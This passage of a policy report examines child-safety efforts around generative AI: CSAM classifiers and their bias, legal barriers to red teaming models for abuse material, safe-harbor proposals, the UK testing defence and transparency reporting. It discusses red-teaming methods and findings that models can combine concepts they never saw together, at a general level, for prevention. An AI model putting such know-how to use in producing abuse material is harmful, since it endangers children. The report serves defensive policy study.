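The University of Kent is studying how the spread of AI-generated material may change the attitudes, norms and behaviour of people who engage with CSAM. This matters for prevention because synthetic images might make abuse seem more normal to some of these people, or give them the excuse that no child was hurt. The other two projects concern young people. Western Sydney University's *Youth Voices on AI* involves them in work on AI safety so that companies' policies better reflect their concerns. SaferNet Brasil is using interviews and workshops to learn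 how Brazilian adolescents experience and misuse generative AI.

Another Kent project, on people who search for CSAM, is the coalition's best example of research changing a product. Google used the project's results to revise the warnings that appear after such searches, with links to helplines. The Tech Coalition reports "measurable reductions" in harmful searching but gives no figures.

In August 2026 the coalition announced three new grantees, who share just over $240,000 (Safe Online, 2026). Safe Online chose the research topics with coalition members. In the only project mainly about generative AI, Sameer Hinduja of Florida Atlantic University will survey about 3,500 Americans aged 13 to 17 about chatbots. His team will ask whether conversations turn sexual, whether the chatbot encourages secrecy or isolation from trusted adults, and whether the contact could lead to sextortion. It will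 then use machine learning to turn the answers into risk profiles for companies' safety staff. The survey can show which experiences tend to occur together, but it can't prove that a chatbot caused the harm a teenager describes.

A second team, at Sheffield Hallam University, will test a model of grooming in virtual reality against popular games such as Roblox and Minecraft. The third, led by Behavioral Health Global, has 1.6 million messages from networks that abuse young people for the sake of cruelty. It will train a classifier on them, test it on messages collected later, and then release it openly. Testing on later messages is sensible because these groups may change their language once companies learn to recognise it.

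### OpenAI's detection tool

At the July 2026 meeting, participants discussed how to divide the work among the companies that train AI models, those that build products on them, and the platforms where the output ends up. The Tech Coalition's October 28 article, *Child safety and generative AI*, returned to the gaps between sectors. On November 16, in *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse*, OpenAI announced the release of an image classifier for CSAM that could narrow one of those gaps. The classifier is free to organisations that OpenAI approves.

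NCMEC helped OpenAI train and evaluate the classifier. OpenAI says the classifier is the first widely available one with a separate signal for images that may be AI-generated, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026). That signal could help a company complete an NCMEC report, but it does not show whether the image started as a photograph of a real child.

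OpenAI engaged the coalition and ROOST to help share access to the classifier, and the coalition contributed to the CSAM guidance for developers that OpenAI published with it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also jointly commissioned the coalition to write guidance on disclosures of abuse made to AI systems, such as a child telling a chatbot that an adult is hurting them. Responding to these disclosures is a different problem from detecting images, and the companies' experience with file scanning will not help much with it.

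Approved organisations must be able to review flagged images and report to NCMEC. ROOST offers free software, Coop, that does both, so small companies do not have to build their own. In OpenAI's test on images that users had uploaded, the new classifier flagged 48% fewer images than the company's existing tool while finding about as many abusive ones. One early user, the AI media company fal, found that 72% of the high-confidence flags were previously unknown CSAM.

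OpenAI also published a model card, a document that describes how a model was built, how well it performs and where it is weak. ROOST calls it the first for any CSAM classifier. The most troubling result is a racial gap in detection. *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* (Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues, 2026) reports that the classifier's main detection signal caught about 61.3% of the abuse images tagged as showing Black children, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups.

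Rodriguez and colleagues praise OpenAI for publishing the gap and want it to investigate the causes. They suspect that rival classifiers have similar biases, but nobody can check because the other developers publish no model cards. One of them, Camille François, works at ROOST, so their praise is not entirely disinterested. They are right, though, that a company must know about a weakness to plan for it, for example by sending more borderline images to human reviewers.

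The card also reports weaker results for the youngest children and no tests on video. It warns that accuracy on a company's real traffic may differ greatly from accuracy on a prepared test set. OpenAI has called for shared, independent benchmarks, and ROOST has begun studying how accurate the available CSAM detection tools are.

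## Guidance on testing AI models and publishing the results

In April 2024 Thorn and another nonprofit, All Tech Is Human, issued Safety by Design principles for companies that build or host generative AI. Mithani (2025), in *How Congress Could Stifle The Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*, names Meta, Microsoft, Anthropic and the model-sharing site Civitai among the companies that committed to them. Several Tech Coalition members have signed the principles. The Coalition did not write them, but its own guidance covers many of the same topics.

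Signatories promise that while developing a model they will remove CSAM from the training data, report it, and test repeatedly whether the model can produce such material. They also promise to act against abusive use when they release the model. Search engines and companies that host other people's models also promise to remove nudify services and models built to generate CSAM. Meta published the full text when it signed and said it would apply the principles "as appropriate" and report on its progress.

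The wording gives companies a lot of discretion. For example, they commit to testing "within the bounds of law", and the most direct test is illegal in most places.

### The coalition's safeguards and Pathways

The Tech Coalition says its approach reflects how "some" members work. Under this approach, a company first studies how people might misuse its product, then removes harmful material from the training data and tests the model. After release, an input filter checks each request before the model acts on it, and an output filter checks the result before the user sees it. The company keeps revising these safeguards and shares what it learns with other members.

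In *Your generative AI product is evolving fast*, Katia Potapov, the coalition's vice president of membership development, turns this outline into questions for companies. She asks whether a company considers misuse before it adds a feature such as voice or memory, or only after the first incident, and whether its filters recognise patterns such as coercion or just explicit words. Her most useful warning is that admitting only adults doesn't remove the risk, because an adult can use a text generator to write messages for grooming a child on another service.

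Kale, Portnoff and colleagues (2026) write in *Position* that most AI-generated abuse material comes from open-source models, which people can download and alter. Once someone has downloaded a model, its developer can no longer enforce filters or moderate its use, so the work done before release matters most for these models.

Stability AI, which makes the Stable Diffusion image models, has faced this problem. In one US case, police alleged that a man had used Stable Diffusion, with additions made by other users, to generate photorealistic images of minors, according to an NBC News report quoted by Stanford CIS, a law school research centre. Stability AI told NBC that it had always prohibited such use.

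Stability AI joined Pathways, the coalition's free program for non-members, in 2025 and became a full member later that year. Five other Pathways participants also became members in 2025, so six of the coalition's thirteen new members that year came through the program. Pathways includes guidance written for AI developers, which is more detailed than the coalition's public risk check. The risk check has five questions for any company that builds or deploys generative AI. They cover whether the company publishes child-safety standards, assesses the risks in its training data, tests for misuse, has a procedure for harmful outputs and publishes safety reports.

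Patricia Wood, who leads harm prevention at Stability AI, said Pathways had "affirmed" safeguards the company was already putting into practice and had helped it prepare its first transparency report. Wizz is better evidence that the program changes what companies do, because the social app set up reporting to NCMEC in order to join.

### Why developers test substitutes

A company that wants to know whether its model can produce CSAM can't simply ask it to. Making or holding AI-generated CSAM is generally a crime in the United States, and federal law has no exception for tests. Kale and colleagues set out who may do what under US law:

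| Who | Access CSAM | Access its hashes | Train a model on it | Generate it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General public | No | No | No | No |
| AI developers and hosts | Only in limited cases | Yes | Only in limited cases | No |
| Hotlines such as NCMEC | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Law enforcement | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Only law enforcement can directly test whether a model produces CSAM, and Kale and colleagues say agencies may lack the money or expertise to do it. Developers either test lawful substitutes or avoid the subject. Potapov advises developers to involve lawyers before testing starts, to design exercises that do not seek CSAM, and to decide in advance what staff will do if some appears anyway.

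Researchers use substitutes too. Kale and colleagues tested whether an image model can combine two things it has only seen separately. They trained models on photographs of blond people and, separately, of people wearing glasses. The models could then produce blond people in glasses without having seen any. Elissa Redmiles of Georgetown University told Mithani about a similar result. Her team filtered out about 94% of the pictures of children from a model's training data, and the model could still produce a child wearing glasses.

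These experiments matter because a model might combine adult sexual content with ordinary pictures of children, even if a developer has removed every abuse image from its training data. They don't prove that any particular model will do this, and adding glasses to a face is a fairly simple combination. But they are a good reason not to accept clean training data as proof that a model is safe.

The deeper difficulty is that a developer can't find out how good its substitute is. Researchers normally check a substitute against the real thing at least once, but here that check would be a crime. A model could therefore pass every lawful test and still fail the one that would be illegal to run. The paper deserves credit for stating plainly what red teaming can't establish, especially since Rebecca Portnoff, one of its two lead authors, works at Thorn, which promotes red teaming as one of the most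 important safeguards.

### The case for a safe harbor

Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford, has made the best-known case for changing US law. She and two colleagues interviewed 52 people for a 2025 study described in Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *New Report on AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*. She told Mithani that testers work "with one hand tied behind their backs" while offenders accept no such limits. She also said that a company that sincerely wants to make its model safer takes a legal risk by testing it.

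Pfefferkorn prefers a safe harbor, a narrow law that would protect companies from prosecution for this kind of testing. She considers the alternatives weaker. The Justice Department could publicly promise not to prosecute, as it did in 2022 for good-faith computer security research, but it could withdraw the promise at any time. An executive order could also be withdrawn at any time. Private agreements between the department and individual companies would be slow and would not reach most developers. Arkansas has exempted adversarial testing from its state law, but the exemption does not protect against federal charges.

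Thorn's experience supports her point. David Rust-Smith, an engineer there, told Mithani that Thorn would do more red teaming if it knew which parts were legally risky. When one of Thorn's models performs badly, its engineers have to wait for feedback from partners who are allowed to look at the material.

One objection to a safe harbor is that an offender could pose as a tester. Pfefferkorn would limit protection to a company's employees and contractors, which helps, though an offender could still be hired as one. She has also heard the objection in Congress that a safe harbor would help big technology companies when they deserve punishment. That seems a poor reason to leave a model untested, since children are harmed if it fails.

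The harm that testing itself can cause deserves more attention. A model trained on real abuse images might produce a picture resembling a real victim, and someone may have to look at it. Kale and colleagues warn that exposure to CSAM can cause trauma. A good law would therefore have to specify who may see the results, how testers must store them and when they must destroy them.

OpenAI's *Protecting Children in the Age of Generative AI* (2026) urges states to give legal protection to good-faith safety research and red teaming, but not to negligent or reckless conduct. It also asks federal policymakers for clear legal protection for image-based red teaming done with the Justice Department. The federal request matters more, as Arkansas illustrates. The change would benefit OpenAI, and if its competitors tested their models more thoroughly as a result, their users would benefit too.

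Congress has been considering a narrower bill from Senators John Cornyn and Andy Kim. It would create voluntary guidance on finding CSAM in training data and offer legal protection to companies that follow it in good faith. The bill had not reached a floor vote by June 2026, according to PolicySoup's *S. 2381 (119th) Bill Overview*. The bill deals with screening training data, so it would not address Pfefferkorn's main concern, the images that testers generate.

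### Authorised testing in Britain

Britain has gone further. In *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments*, the Home Office minister David Hanson (2025) explained that existing law blocked companies from testing for CSAM or exposed them to serious legal risk. He proposed a "technology testing defence" for people the government authorises. It would also cover tests for extreme pornography, intimate images made without consent and advice on grooming.

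The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* became law on April 29, 2026. Before a company can start testing under the Act, ministers must make regulations that create the defence, and they must authorise the company. This addresses the worry about impostors better than a general exemption would, but it could be slow, and a small developer may struggle to get approval.

The Act also makes it a crime to make, possess or supply an image generator designed or adapted to produce child abuse images, with a maximum sentence of five years. The government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) says ministers can allow chosen organisations to possess such a generator to find out what it can do. Parliament left the start date to be fixed later, and the offence was still not in force in August.

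When the government announced the plan in November 2025, some campaigners said it should go further and, among other things, require developers to use the new defence, as the BBC reported in *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing*. An American safe harbor would have the same limitation. It would allow companies to test their models without requiring them to, so a company that preferred not to know the results could still choose not to test.

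### What the coalition means by good testing

The Tech Coalition's six-page paper *How red teaming can help reduce child safety risks in generative AI* (July 2026) takes current law as given. It accepts that legal limits reduce what tests can reveal, but argues that lawful tests still find real weaknesses.

Good red teaming, according to the paper, has six qualities:

- It is risk-based, starting from how offenders behave and what the system can do.
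- It is realistic, covering different languages, media and longer exchanges instead of a fixed list of prompts.
- It is expert-informed, so that specialists in child safety and law help choose the tests and judge the results.
- It is rigorous, with consistent criteria and enough attempts to tell a recurring weakness from a fluke.
- It is iterative, with new tests as the model and its misuse change.
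- It is transparent about the method and its limits.

This is sensible advice, and a company new to the subject could plan a program around it. But it would be hard for a company to fall short of it, because the paper doesn't specify how many tests are enough, which model changes require a new round, or when to bring in an outside tester.

The paper distinguishes manual from automated testing. A skilled person can discover a kind of failure that nobody had thought of, but can make only a limited number of attempts. Software can make millions of attempts and produce useful statistics, but is less likely to find something new. Manual testers deliberately look for weak points, so the failure rate they record is a poor guide to how often ordinary use would go wrong.

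### Why failure counts mislead

The coalition rightly points out that a count of harmful outputs from a company's tests means little by itself. In its example, 500 harmful outputs would be a failure rate of 50% if the company made 1,000 attempts, but 0.005% if it made 10 million. A count may also rise because the testers improved or started looking at a new kind of harm.

The rate of harmful outputs depends on how difficult the test attempts are, so ten million easy attempts can produce a lower rate than a thousand difficult ones on the same model. Even a tiny rate can mean many harmful outputs on a popular service. At a rate of 0.005%, 100 million hostile requests would produce 5,000 of them.

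The coalition also argues that focusing on the number of failures may discourage companies from testing. This is plausible, because if one company reports 5,000 failures and its rival reports 50, the rival will look safer even if it hardly tested. The first company might well publish less the next year or test less thoroughly.

But schools need some way to compare chatbots before choosing one, and regulators need to know whether this year's model is safer than last year's. The Tech Coalition advises such readers to ask about the quality of the testing and to be careful when comparing companies, because their methods vary. It doesn't name a set of figures that every company should publish, so its advice gives readers good reasons to distrust any comparison but no way to make a better one. This suits the companies that fund the coalition, though the coalition itself was willing to publicise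 the rise in its milepost count.

Companies can better address a misleading number by publishing more numbers with it. A company could give the number of attempts, the share that failed, the severity of the failures and whether people or software ran the tests. It could also run the same tests on each new version of its model and publish the change, without revealing any prompts. The results would show whether each company was improving, but would not rank companies against each other.

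A fair ranking would need a common test, preferably one run by an outside body. No standard CSAM test set exists because evaluators can't legally hold the material. Kale and colleagues want governments to let vetted institutions evaluate models securely and to fund public benchmarks of safety technology. Transparency is one reason for a safe harbor, since without some legal route for outside testers, the public has to rely on whatever each company chooses to measure.

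### Reporting under the Trust framework

The Tech Coalition's Trust framework is a voluntary guide to what companies should publish about their child-safety work. It dates from 2022, and the coalition revised it in 2024. In 2026 the coalition added *Transparency reporting for generative AI*, which applies the framework to model developers and keeps its three categories.

Under policies and practices, a developer explains which uses it forbids and how large a change to a model triggers a new safety evaluation. Under processes and systems, it describes where its training data came from, how it cleaned the data, how it tests the model and how the model responds to harmful requests. The addition suggests distinguishing users who break a rule by accident from those trying to get around it.

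The outcomes every company should report are the amount of exploitation material and the number of accounts it found and acted on, and the number of reports it sent to the authorities. The addition encourages developers to report separately what they found in training data and what came from red teaming, which leaves a clearer count of what users did.

Separating the reports could greatly change how readers interpret a developer's total. A developer might send 100,000 reports in a year, of which 95,000 concern old images in its training data, 1,000 come from its own tests and 4,000 concern users. The breakdown shows that most of the material was already on the internet when the developer collected it, whereas the total alone could be mistaken for evidence of an enormous problem with users. The same breakdown from every large developer would make NCMEC's yearly total for AI easier to interpret.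 The coalition has said it will add a reporting template for training data to the two it already has.

The addition still doesn't cover how many tests developers ran, an omission that should have been obvious from the July paper. A company could follow it closely and report 500 harmful outputs from red teaming, and readers still couldn't tell whether the rate was 50% or 0.005%. The separate counts are also optional, even for companies that adopt the voluntary framework.

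The addition calls for much more than two members had disclosed in earlier statements. Meta said in 2024 that it conducted "extensive red teaming exercises" on child exploitation with experts and fixed the weaknesses they found. Anthropic told Mithani in 2025 that its own experts did such testing and continued to assess what its models could do. Neither statement explains the method or gives a result, so a reader could not use either to judge the quality of the testing. Both statements came before the addition, so they do not show that the companies ignored it.

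### How many members do this

In the coalition's survey for 2025, 49 of the 57 members that answered (86%) said they used formal safety-by-design reviews, which consider risks to children while a product is still in development. Only 25 (44%) said they used red teaming. Some members don't build AI models, so the lower figure is not necessarily a failure. The survey would be more useful if it reported how many members build models and how many of those use red teaming.

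Twenty-five of the 57 members also reported full alignment with the Trust framework, 17 reported partial alignment, and 15 reported neither. The 25 that reported full alignment may not be the same 25 that did red teaming. All the answers describe the framework as it stood before the coalition published the addition for AI, so they don't show how many developers separate their training data from their users' activity.

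The Tech Coalition says its board reviews members' mileposts, but it describes no penalty for a member that skips red teaming or publishes nothing. Potapov tells prospective members that the coalition is "not here to audit your platform or tell you what to build". This probably makes it easier to recruit nervous start-ups, which may then learn a good deal from their peers. Membership alone is therefore little assurance that a company has tested its model.

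Jeff Jackson and Derek Brown, the attorneys general of North Carolina and Utah, wrote in their foreword to OpenAI's proposals that the strength of a voluntary framework depends on how specific its commitments are and how willing its companies are to answer for them. The coalition could ask more of model developers without becoming a regulator, as it already does of Lantern's participants through their yearly compliance review.
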